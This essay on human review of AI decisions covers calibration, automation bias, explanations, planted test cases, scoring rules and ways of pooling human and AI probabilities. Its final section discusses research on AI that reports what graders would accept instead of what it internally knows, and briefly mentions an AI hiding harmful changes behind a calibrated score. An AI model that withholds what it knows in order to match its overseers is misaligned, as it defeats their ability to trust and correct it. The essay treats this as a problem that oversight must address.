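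Asking about harmless changes also makes the reviewer consider the innocent explanation for what she saw. In *Are You Really Sure*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried a similar technique, "think the opposite", with people predicting strangers' incomes. Both this technique and telling people how well calibrated they had been brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but they found thinking of the opposite more demanding and liked it less. In a further experiment, calibrating people's confidence made them less likely to reject good advice from an AI, but no less likely to accept bad advice.

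The row for what the reviewer couldn't find out is included because people are less willing to admit ignorance once an AI has offered an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were difficult, and the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but hardly any did when they had access to the AI. Those with access were right about a third as often as those without it, and nearly twice as confident.

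For cases in the random sample that the company uses to measure its reviewers, the form should also ask for an overall probability before it shows the AI's report. For other cases, the reviewer's observations are enough.

### Does judging first protect people from a failing AI?

A randomized study published in November 2026 found that people were no better at noticing an AI's mistakes when they formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Medical writers often recommend this order for doctors because they expect someone who has already thought about a case to notice when the AI is wrong. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists an independent first read among the features of a safe design, and the sepsis review also recommends one.

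In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

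The physicians' final answers got worse as the AI did, falling from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first, but the groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether they had noticed changes in the system.

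This is good evidence that a first judgment isn't enough to protect people from a failing AI, but much weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The gap of 12.5 percentage points is little more than one recording in ten, and a simple comparison of the two groups in that block gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 27 points. The study's own test of whether the groups diverged over the four blocks was significant (p = 0.037). But in the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that the system was broken, and they can't tell how much of the result came from that.

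The physicians' first answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. The physicians had evidently formed sound opinions and then abandoned some of them. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the experiment even though the accuracy of those answers didn't, and it fell before their trust in the AI did.

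Being contradicted may be part of the reason. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment in which 440 people received advice that disagreed with their judgment. Advice labeled as coming from an AI lowered their confidence, especially among those who rejected it. A physician who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's will notice every disagreement, and if she believes the AI is 96% accurate, she may reasonably conclude that her own judgment is slipping.

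Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to the procedure above. The physicians had no evidence of their own to record, because they and the AI were judging the same short recording. When the AI disagreed, they could only listen again, whereas Ines would still have a failed trial run as evidence. The AI also gave only "normal" or "abnormal", with no probability, and its advertised accuracy was false by the second block. A calibrated AI that was right half the time would have reported 50%, and the physicians would have had less reason to defer to it.

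The results support locking reviewers' first answers. A company that lets reviewers overwrite them loses information when the AI is failing, including one of the few early signs of trouble, a growing gap between the AI's answers and the reviewers' first answers. Locking a first answer doesn't mean it should override the AI's. In the first block, the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, and the physicians would have done better by agreeing with it.

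### Whether explanations help

Many AI systems give reasons for their answers to help people catch mistakes. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that this can't help an ideal reader. An explanation computed from the case and the AI's prediction is a garbling of the two, so someone who has both and makes full use of them learns nothing more about the outcome. Explanations can still help real people, who overlook things in the file, but they don't give a reviewer private evidence. Experiments are needed to find out whether they improve her decisions.

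One of the largest field experiments took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 228 people screen 48 applications to a health competition, with up to two and a half minutes for each. Seventy-two were staff, judges or others connected with MIT Solve, and the rest were students. Each person worked under two of three conditions: with no AI, with GPT-4's recommendations to pass or fail the application, or with those recommendations and a written rationale. This is how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's, including the decisions of people who couldn't see them:

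| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Most of the effect came from the recommendation, and the rationale added a little. The extra agreement was on matters of opinion, such as whether an application was good enough to deserve an outside reader's time. When the AI recommended failing an application on such grounds, people with a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than people without one. The rationale made no significant difference on factual questions, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, presumably because people are harder to persuade about facts they can look up in the application.

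The rationales increased agreement but don't seem to have improved decisions. A later account of the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), found that people did better with either kind of AI help than with none, but that the rationales brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because people who read a rationale were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. Both results use an expert panel's opinion as the standard, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected ventures would have succeeded.

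Other experiments had similar results but are less conclusive. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that it was right. This suggests showing only the probability, but SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that in the August 2026 revision of the study, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance. It also reports that the researchers removed the word "persuasion" from the paper, which they had first called "The Persuasion Paradox".

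An AI's explanation could make reviewers less likely to contribute their own evidence by drawing their attention away from the case. The eye-tracking study *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that when an AI explained its advice about a nursing rota, people looked more at the explanation and less at the rota. They liked the explanations, but the explanations didn't change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt.

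A different kind of explanation has done better. In the house-price experiment described earlier, Guo and colleagues used other people's unaided guesses to identify which features of a house gave the AI information that people tended to miss, then highlighted those features for some participants. With the AI that had more information than the participants, showing the highlights beside an ordinary explanation reduced people's error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary explanation alone and 6.0 for the AI's prediction with no explanation. With the AI that had little to add, the highlighted version reduced error by only 5.3 points, less than that AI achieved on average. The researchers had created the gap in knowledge themselves by disguising two features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so it is not yet known how well the highlights work when the gap arises naturally.

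An AI's explanation is probably most useful to a software reviewer when she can check it. If she reads "This change writes to a table that the nightly payment job also uses", she knows what to test. A paragraph on the general dangers of database changes would give her only a reason to agree. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends tying explanations to evidence that a pathologist can inspect, such as a table of individual cells. The company should show even a good explanation only after the reviewer has recorded her findings, because seeing it earlier would direct her attention to whatever the AI has already examined.

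### Planted cases

A company that asks reviewers for new evidence also has to know whether they are collecting it. It can test this by planting a case whose fault shows up only when the reviewer carries out the check. For example, it could prepare a change that looks correct when read but always fails its trial run, so a reviewer who reports a clean run hasn't run the trial.

Planted errors are particularly useful after the AI has been right for a long time. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced readers were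 80% and 20%. Reviewers may therefore need testing later, even if they passed a test on their first day or have twenty years' experience.

Planted cases can teach reviewers the wrong base rate. Among 1,000 changes to which the AI assigns a 1% chance of harm, about ten are harmful. If the company adds 30 planted harmful ones, a reviewer who catches everything will see harm in about 4% of cases and may start blocking changes that she should approve. Telling reviewers how many cases are planted helps, and so does asking them for the strength of their evidence rather than an overall probability. The company should also plant some harmless changes that look alarming, because otherwise reviewers can pass by rejecting anything odd. It has to keep all planted cases out of the calibration record and automatically block any planted fault from going live if a reviewer approves it.

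### Paying for accurate evidence

Reviewers who earn the same whatever they write have little reason to spend two hours on a trial run. Paying them for accuracy can help, but many obvious schemes reward exaggeration. Suppose a reviewer states a probability of harm and is paid $10, minus $10 times the gap between her figure and the outcome (1 if harm occurs, 0 if it doesn't). If she believes the chance is 40%, she can expect to earn $5.20 by saying so and $6.00 by saying 0%.

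A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people can expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. One such rule pays $10 minus $10 times the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who believes the probability is 40% can then expect $7.60 for saying 40%, $7.20 for saying 20% and $6.00 for saying 0%.

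Even under a proper scoring rule, a reviewer paid for the accuracy of her final probability can earn a good bonus by copying a well-calibrated AI. The company should instead pay her for how much her evidence improves on the AI's report. Ines's failed run raises the probability of harm from 20% to 60%. If the change is harmful, the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16; if it is harmless, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.36. With a 60% chance of harm, the expected improvement is 0.16. A clean run, which lowers the probability to 10%, takes the same two hours but has an expected improvement of only 0.01. The company should therefore also pay for the time a check takes, whatever the result, or reviewers will look for evidence of harm to earn more.

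Blocked changes need separate treatment because they usually have no outcome to score. In Guo, Ustun and Hullman's biopsy example, a physician who orders a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't. A physician who doesn't order one likewise never learns the outcome, and scores a fixed amount in between. That amount is also the threshold for ordering, so at 0.5 the physician does best to order a biopsy only if the disease is more likely than not. A software company could use the same rule and pay reviewers 1 for approving a harmless change, 0 for approving a harmful one and 0.7 for blocking. Reviewers would then do best to approve changes that are at least 70% likely to be safe. If the company paid 0.9 for blocking, to be cautious, they would block most of the changes to which the AI gives a 20% chance of harm.

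Financial incentives have only a limited effect on the habits described above. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often, but they still admitted it far less often than people who had no AI. The fact-checkers in the Wikipedia experiment stayed overconfident despite a bonus for accurate probabilities.

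### Second reviewers and the effort of saying no

A second reviewer helps only if she gives her answer before seeing the first one's. In MIT Solve's normal process, two people screen each application separately and meet only if they disagree. If two software reviewers each catch 60% of harmful changes and their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If the second always agrees with the first, they catch only 60%, and the review still takes two people.

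Two people who read the same file will tend to miss the same things even if they never speak, so it is better to give them different checks. For example, one could do the trial run while the other calls the database team. Adding a second reviewer also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of harmless changes and either one can block, the company will hold up 19% of them. Each reviewer may also take less care when paired, which the company can detect by comparing how many planted cases each person catches alone and in a pair.

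Finally, approving and rejecting should take about the same effort. If a rejection requires a written justification and a meeting with the author, while an approval takes one click, a tired reviewer will approve. The form above avoids this because Ines has to fill in the same rows whatever she recommends. An AI can also make one decision easier than the other. Screeners at MIT Solve had to name the criterion an application failed, but did not have to justify a pass. The AI's recommendations to fail already included the criterion, which may be one reason they followed the AI more readily when it recommended rejection.

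Requiring equal effort can become a burden. Reviewers who must write a paragraph on every harmless change will soon paste in the same one. Short factual questions, such as how long the trial run took, are harder to answer by rote, particularly if the answer is different each time. The company can also check the answers against the system's logs.

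## Combining the two judgments and choosing which cases to review

Ines's trial run has failed, and on that evidence alone she would give the change a 24% chance of being harmful. The AI, which hasn't seen the run, gives it 20%. If the two figures come from separate evidence, the correct combined estimate is still the 60% worked out earlier, though many people would settle on about 22%.

### Multiplying the odds

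The 24% comes from the failure rates used earlier. Trial runs fail for 60% of harmful changes and 10% of harmless ones. If the company ran all 10,000 of its changes, 300 harmful and 950 harmless ones would fail, and 300 out of 1,250 is 24%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would use the base-rate odds of 1/19 once and multiply them by both likelihood ratios. This gives odds of 1/19 × 4.75 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

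A company usually has two probabilities, not two likelihood ratios. Each probability already includes the base rate, so multiplying their odds counts it twice. Dividing by it once corrects that:

$$\text{combined odds} = \frac{\text{AI's odds} \times \text{reviewer's odds}}{\text{base-rate odds}} = \frac{1/4 \times 6/19}{1/19} = \frac{6}{4}$$

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, list what this formula assumes. Both probabilities must be calibrated, both must start from the same prior, and the two pieces of evidence must be independent given the outcome. The last condition means that a failed run is equally common among harmful changes whatever the AI reported, and likewise among harmless ones. This differs from the conditional independence discussed earlier, under which the reviewer adds nothing once the report is known. Here her evidence keeps its full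 factor of 6. The company can check this condition by seeing whether, in every row of its table, runs fail for about 60% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones.

Forgetting to divide gives 7%, which is lower than either figure. In a simulation with a base rate of 30%, Tammet and colleagues found that this mistake lost about 16% of the information in the two reports.

Whether a report raises or lowers the probability depends on the base rate. If the base rate is 5%, two independent reports of 20% each raise the probability, and together they give 54%. If the base rate is 50%, the same reports each lower it, and together they give 6%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a medical example in which a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability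 of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. One flag might not be enough to justify treatment, but two probably would be.

Averaging suits a different kind of problem, such as a claim with more than one possible meaning. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it means the English city and 80% if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%. But an average can never exceed the higher figure, so it can't represent evidence that accumulates. Averaging log-odds has the same limitation and also gives 22% for Ines's change. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging log-odds gives the answer of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's, and asks why one wouldn't add the evidence instead.

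Averaging also has a logical problem. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proved in 2018 that you can't defer to each of two experts separately and also split the difference when they disagree. *How to serve two epistemic masters* illustrates this with a forecaster who gives rain an unusually low 1% chance. Deferring to her means believing 1%. But the other forecaster's figure is probably higher, so if you plan to average the two, you should already expect to end up above 1%.

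### When the evidence overlaps

If the reviewer reached her 24% by reading the same code as the AI, the combined estimate of 60% is far too high. If the AI's evidence already includes all of hers, the combined estimate should stay at 20%. The error grows with the number of estimates combined. Someone who ran the same AI ten times, got 20% each time and treated the answers as independent would conclude that the change was more than 99.99% likely to be harmful.

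Nalisnick and colleagues tested a method of combining human and AI judgments that assumes the two are independent. They paired an image classifier with people who had labeled the same images, and varied how well calibrated the classifier was. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. They then used pictures of skin lesions, with a second computer model standing in for the human. When the simulated human had only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated classifier produced the best combination. When the simulated human saw the same pictures as the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier. Treating the two judgments as independent counts their shared evidence twice, which does the most harm when the AI already makes full use of that evidence.

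*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when people who make this mistake should have an AI's help. In its model, a person and an AI estimate the same quantity from equally useful clues, some of which they share. The overlap is the proportion of the AI's clues that the person already has. She knows how good each source is but treats them as independent. The thresholds below follow from the paper's formulas if her own clues are worth as much as what everyone knew beforehand:

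| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Until the AI has about 1.5 times as many clues as she has | Beyond that |
| Middle (67%) | Until the AI has about 0.7 times as many | Between about 0.7 and 1.1 times | Beyond that |
| High (85%) | Until the AI has as many as she has | Never | Beyond that |

The boundary between low and middle overlap is always 50%. The boundary between middle and high overlap depends on how strong her own evidence is, and here it is 75%. With middle or high overlap, a weak AI does little harm, adding at most about 2% to squared error in the middle row and 7% in the bottom row.

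The paper argues that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, if newer models take more clues from the same sources. The overlap can change when the AI gets a new source, such as web search.

The last column exists only because the person combines the evidence badly. It would be empty if software combined the two sources correctly.

### Fitting a rule to past cases

The company rarely knows the overlap, but it can estimate how much weight each judgment deserves. It can reuse the regression that measures what she adds, with her unaided probability in place of her yes or no:

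$$\text{combined log-odds} = a + b \times \text{AI's log-odds} + c \times \text{reviewer's log-odds}$$

When the two judgments rest on separate evidence, *b* and *c* are both 1 and *a* cancels the extra base rate, so the result is the odds formula again. Overlap usually lowers *c*. Suppose the fitted weights are 1 for the AI and 0.4 for her, with *a* set so that a neutral 5% from her changes nothing. Her failed run then multiplies the odds by 6 to the power of 0.4, or about 2, and the combined estimate is 34%.

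A low weight can mean that the reviewer's evidence overlaps with the AI's or that she overstates her confidence. Tammet and colleagues show that if a source has separate evidence but its log-odds are twice what they should be, the right weight is one half. The company can use the fitted weight without knowing which explanation is true, but it would want to know before deciding whether to train the reviewer or give her a different check.

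Without past cases, no fixed rule is safe. DeGroot's two experts, who only ever say 25% or 75%, show why. The table repeats his sixteen cases and adds a mirror image, in which both experts are again calibrated:

| First expert | Second expert | DeGroot's cases | Event happens | Mirror-image cases | Event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
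| 75% | 25% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 75% | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Each expert alone is right 12 times out of 16 in both versions. The rule "predict the event only if both say 75%" is right 15 times in DeGroot's version and 9 times in the mirror image. The rule "predict it if either says 75%" is right 9 times in DeGroot's version and 15 times in the mirror image. Each rule can therefore do worse than either expert alone.

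Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a fixed rule turns calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers and never does worse than the least accurate party, it must always follow the same party, except when another is completely certain. Averaging, majority voting and following whoever is more confident can therefore all do worse than the least accurate party. The ways to avoid this are to know that the judgments are independent or to learn from past cases how they are related.

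The exception for certainty suggests that the reviewer should override the AI only when she is sure it has made an obvious mistake. But her certainty has to be reliable, and the fact-checkers were often wrong when they felt certain.

Even with good data, combining the two judgments may bring no gain. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves, for its own model, that if the errors of the person and the AI are correlated above a critical level, no combination beats the better of the two.

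### Using a source of unknown quality

Sometimes one of the two sources is too new to have a track record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when using an AI of unknown quality is guaranteed to improve a forecaster's average performance. They assume that she knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how they usually relate to the AI's, since AI forecasts are easy to get and only the true answers are hard to get.

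Their rule uses only the surprising part of the AI's forecast. The reviewer first works out what she would expect the AI to forecast, given her own figure. If the AI's forecast is higher than that, she raises her figure by a small fraction of the difference, and if it is lower, she lowers her figure in the same way. This is certain to reduce her average squared error if the AI's forecasts follow the truth to at least some known degree and her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated (the AI tends to be too low when she is too high).

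If the errors may be positively correlated, a guarantee exists only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \text{share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise}$$

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) Suppose δ is 0.4. If half the variance in her forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2, and if only a tenth is, it must be below 0.04. The better she is, the less shared error she can tolerate. Nothing in the algebra depends on which source is human, so it applies equally to a company that trusts its AI and has just hired a reviewer.

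Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, a model from 2025. It was 0.963 on 7,383 forecasts from the ForecastBench benchmark and 0.216 for the results of 43 social-science experiments. They tried prompts that told the model to argue against the obvious answer or look for what people miss. Only one of 12 attempts, which asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments, made the correlation negative (−0.338). That prompt made GPT-5's own forecasts worse, but the robust combination improved on the person's recalibrated forecasts by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

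The 0.963 figure probably exaggerates the overlap. When an event happens that two forecasters both considered unlikely, both are far off, even if they used entirely different evidence. The errors are also suspiciously large. The average squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, while answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. The figures for the experiments are more believable.

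### Which cases to send

Once the company can combine the two judgments, it can work out which cases are worth reviewing. One common rule is to review the cases where the AI is least confident, with probabilities closest to 50%. Another is to review those closest to the decision threshold. A third is to review those where this particular reviewer is most likely to change the action.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, so that the company blocks anything with more than a 30% chance of harm. Ines can do a trial run. Tom can't, but he remembers which old parts of the system no longer carry live traffic, which the AI doesn't know. Suppose that lets him clear 40% of harmless changes, and that he also wrongly clears 4% of harmful ones. If these rates are the same at every report level, the gains are:

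| AI's report | Changes | Action without review | Gain per change from Ines | Gain per change from Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2,800 | Approve | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1,000 | Approve | 0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | Block | 0 | 0.46 |

Ines's time is better spent on the cases closest to the threshold than on those the AI is least confident about. A failed trial run raises a 20% chance of harm to 60%, so the company blocks a change it would have approved. A clean run lowers a 50% chance only to 31%, and the company still blocks the change. Tom's time is better spent on the cases the AI is least confident about. When he clears a change reported at 50%, its chance of harm falls to 9% and the company can approve it. When he can't clear one reported at 20%, the chance rises only to 29%, just short of the threshold, so the company still approves it.

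The third rule is right for both of them, but it needs data about each reviewer. Until the company has those data, the threshold rule is a reasonable substitute, as it was in the chest X-ray study.

Which cases to review also depends on the reviewer's time and catch rate. Tammet and colleagues use a standard formula in which a review costs *C*, releasing a faulty answer costs *L*, and review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds *C*/*L*. If a review costs a fifth as much as releasing a faulty answer, the cutoff is 20%. The formula assumes that the reviewer finds every fault. If she finds 60% of them, the cutoff rises to 33%, even before counting false alarms. If she finds only 13.6%, as Claude Code's testers did, the cutoff is 147%, so no case is worth reviewing.

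The AI's confidence may not be the best way to choose which cases people review. The bookkeeping company that Sinha and Pandey studied trained a separate model to predict whether a reviewer would confirm each entry. Besides the AI's confidence, the model used facts such as how often reviewers had confirmed entries for that vendor and whether the amount was unusual. When people reviewed 20% of entries, choosing them by the AI's confidence left 36.3% of the needed corrections unreviewed, while choosing them with the new model left 29.1%. But an entry counted as correct if the reviewer confirmed it, so the model may partly have learned where reviewers don't look closely.

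No such router can find every case where a person would help. As Nalisnick and colleagues explain, it has to decide whether to send a case without access to what the reviewer knows about it, so it can only use the reviewer's average advantage in similar cases. Nothing in the file would have led a router to send Ines the change that clashed with the database move. Reviewers therefore need a way to select cases for review themselves.

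### Differences between reviewers

Choosing by reviewer requires knowing who is good at what, and the bookkeepers' behavioral scores were a poor guide to that. Sinha and Pandey examined bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, treating each bookkeeper-client pairing separately. In 1,211 pairings, an average of 99.2% of corrections survived other reviewers' checks. In another 577, the average was only 5.2%, yet this second group had the higher behavioral score (76.2 compared with 70.1).

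The contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, because Sinha and Pandey formed the groups by splitting pairings at 85% survival, which guarantees a gap. Between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived at every length of service, so the second group can have made only a small fraction of all corrections, and some of its members may have made too few to judge. A bookkeeper whose client prefers an unusual way of categorizing expenses might also have many corrections reversed without being overconfident. The finding about experience is more useful, because corrections survived about as often in a bookkeeper's first week as after four months, so seniority wouldn't have helped the company choose.

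Sinha and Pandey also tried to estimate how much each reviewer contributed to the quality of the AI's later training, but found that the estimates reflected only how much work each had done. The system settled each recurring type of entry by something close to a majority vote, so removing one reviewer rarely changed the result.

Testing each person's own judgments against outcomes avoids this problem, but most companies will have few outcomes per reviewer. It is safer to start everyone at the weight that fits the whole group and adjust each person's weight gradually as their cases accumulate. Otherwise a reviewer with ten lucky cases could overrule the AI.

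### Reviewing part of a case, or stopping early

A reviewer doesn't always have to judge the whole case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In*, divide a task into parts, have an AI assess all of them, and ask a person about only a few. The best part to ask about is one where the AI's assessment leaves much of the human judgment unexplained and the unexplained portion helps predict the final result. In their linear model, the value of asking about one part is the product of the two:

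$$\text{value} = (\text{effect on the result})^2 \times \text{variance the AI leaves unexplained}$$

They tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They predicted each paper's average review score, on a scale of 1 to 10, from ten aspects such as clarity and originality. With GPT-5-mini's assessments alone, the average error was about 0.70. Adding human judgments on originality, significance and the strength of the evidence reduced it to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments on all ten aspects. The method chose the same three aspects for every paper.

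Asking people about the aspects where the AI was likely to disagree with them worked much worse. An AI that always scores clarity two points too high will constantly disagree with people, but anyone with past data can correct this by subtracting two points. A person is more useful where the AI gives nearly every paper the same mark and human marks vary.

Tan and colleagues used an AI to extract the human judgments from existing reviews instead of asking reviewers about three aspects, and the scores they predicted came from those same reviews. When they predicted other reviewers' scores, two aspects still recovered 86% to 94% of the improvement available from all ten. But the experiment measures how well one can reproduce a committee's opinion, which may not be a good measure of a paper's quality.

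The method never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. A rule based on variation will miss a question that rarely matters but matters a lot when it does. Tan and colleagues recommend that the organization name such questions in advance and always have a person answer them. Doing this for ethics added one question per paper and hardly changed accuracy.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE, a procedure that saves effort by stopping early. For example, a company might want to know whether the failure rate in a large batch is 5% or 10%. For each item, SCALE can ask the AI, ask a person, or ask the AI and then decide whether to ask a person as well. It keeps a running likelihood ratio between the two rates and stops when the evidence is strong enough. A human check after an AI report helps only if it adds information,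 so SCALE mostly pays for human checks where the AI's answer is uninformative.

In simulations, SCALE cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of using only people or only the AI. The savings were largest when the cost of human review was moderate. SCALE assumes that the human check is always right, and it tests a whole batch rather than individual cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to approve tonight's change. It would suit an audit of whether events the AI gives a 1% chance still happen about 1% of the time. Ham and colleagues also provide a version for an AI whose error rates are unknown, which begins with a pilot sample that both the AI and people assess.

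### Keeping a random sample of confident cases

With the routing above, Ines reviews the 1,000 changes reported at 20% and Tom reviews the 200 reported at 50%. Nobody reviews the other 8,800, which include 200 of the company's 500 harmful changes if the AI is calibrated. Neither reviewer could have justified blocking them, so not reviewing them is the right policy, but only as long as the reports stay accurate.

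Suppose the company adopts a new payment library, and the AI keeps reporting a 1% chance of harm for changes that use it when the true chance is 20%. A trial run on each of these changes would be worth 0.6, as it is for any other change with a 20% chance of harm, but no routing rule based on the report will send one to Ines. Refitting the rule on the cases that people reviewed won't close this gap, because none of those cases were reported at 1%.

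The company can fix this by investigating a random sample of the confident cases. If it thoroughly investigates 5% of the 8,800, that is 440 changes, of which about 10 should be harmful. Each sampled change represents 20 confident cases, so the estimate for the whole company is 300 + 20 × 10 = 500 harmful changes, which is correct. If the company counted every investigated change equally, it would get 310 harmful changes out of 1,640, or 19%, nearly four times the true rate.

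Even if the underlying rate of harmful changes stays the same, the number in the sample will usually range from 4 to 17, so a modest rise in the rate could go unnoticed. Sampling new kinds of change more heavily, and adjusting the weights to match, makes a problem like the one with the payment library easier to spot.

Reviewers should receive these cases mixed in with the others and without the AI's report, because a reviewer who knows that the AI rated a change as safe has a good reason to skim it.

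## Overseeing and training an AI that knows more than its reviewer

A calibration audit requires knowing what happened in each case, which is sometimes impossible. Suppose the company asks its AI how likely each software change is to contain a security hole that an attacker could exploit years from now. The AI has read everything the reviewer has read and reasons better than she does, so she should copy its figure if it is calibrated. But the company has no record that could show whether the AI is calibrated on this kind of question, because its engineers would miss many of the holes however long they looked.

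### Why good calibration may not carry over

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a hole that engineers can find, and another 30 contain a hole that they can't. An AI able to recognize every hole could report what it believes and flag all 80, or it could flag only the 50 that the engineers would confirm. Paul Christiano and colleagues named these two kinds of AI in 2021. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that a "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

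The engineers' record lists 50 holes. The simulator matches that record perfectly, while the honest AI appears to have raised 30 false alarms. An audit against that record would favor the wrong AI, and so would training that rewards agreement with the engineers. If the company leaves out the 30 difficult changes, both AIs flag the same 50 of the remaining 970, so no test on those changes can distinguish them.

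Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general version of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If the people who grade an AI's answers make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the best possible score simulates its graders. If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some on other questions, training may still produce a simulator, because a simulator and an honest AI would earn the same score.

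The second result shows only what may happen and gives no probability. It assumes that the training method doesn't favor any AI over others that are equally capable, but a real method might happen to favor honest ones. It also covers only methods that depend on the AI's behavior, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine its internal workings. Still, it means that a perfect score on checkable questions can't guarantee honesty on the rest.

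Experiments with small models show that confidence can fail in this way too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that steer a model on hard questions using answers to easy ones, or no answers at all. When the researchers mixed school mathematics with statements of political opinion, which have no correct answer, every method produced about as much confidence on the opinions as on the mathematics. In another test, they asked which political statements were factually correct, and the labels from almost every method followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 that answered without step-by-step reasoning, so newer systems may do better. The researchers could see these failures only because they had the right answers,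 which a company using the methods on questions beyond human ability would lack.

A reviewer who defers on the security holes is therefore assuming that an AI which is honest where people can check is also honest where they can't. She can't test this assumption case by case, because she would already need to know the answer. It could be false because the AI may simply have learned what earns approval, even if it isn't plotting like the one that hid harmful changes behind a calibrated 9.9%.

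### What copied answers do to training

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. Raters judge the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they approve of. A rater who knows less than the AI can often judge more accurately by copying the AI's judgments, but the copied judgments are useless for training.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence each time, and is right on 800. One group of raters approves whatever the AI says. Another group judges independently and approves 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones:

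| | Raters who copy | Raters who judge independently |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 800 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| Wrong answers approved | 200 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Raters' judgments that are correct | 80% | 70% |
| Share right among approved answers | 80% | 90% |
| Share right among rejected answers | – | 63% |

The copied judgments are correct more often, but they don't help identify which answers are wrong. Their likelihood ratio is 1, while approval by an independent rater multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 70/30, or about 2.3.

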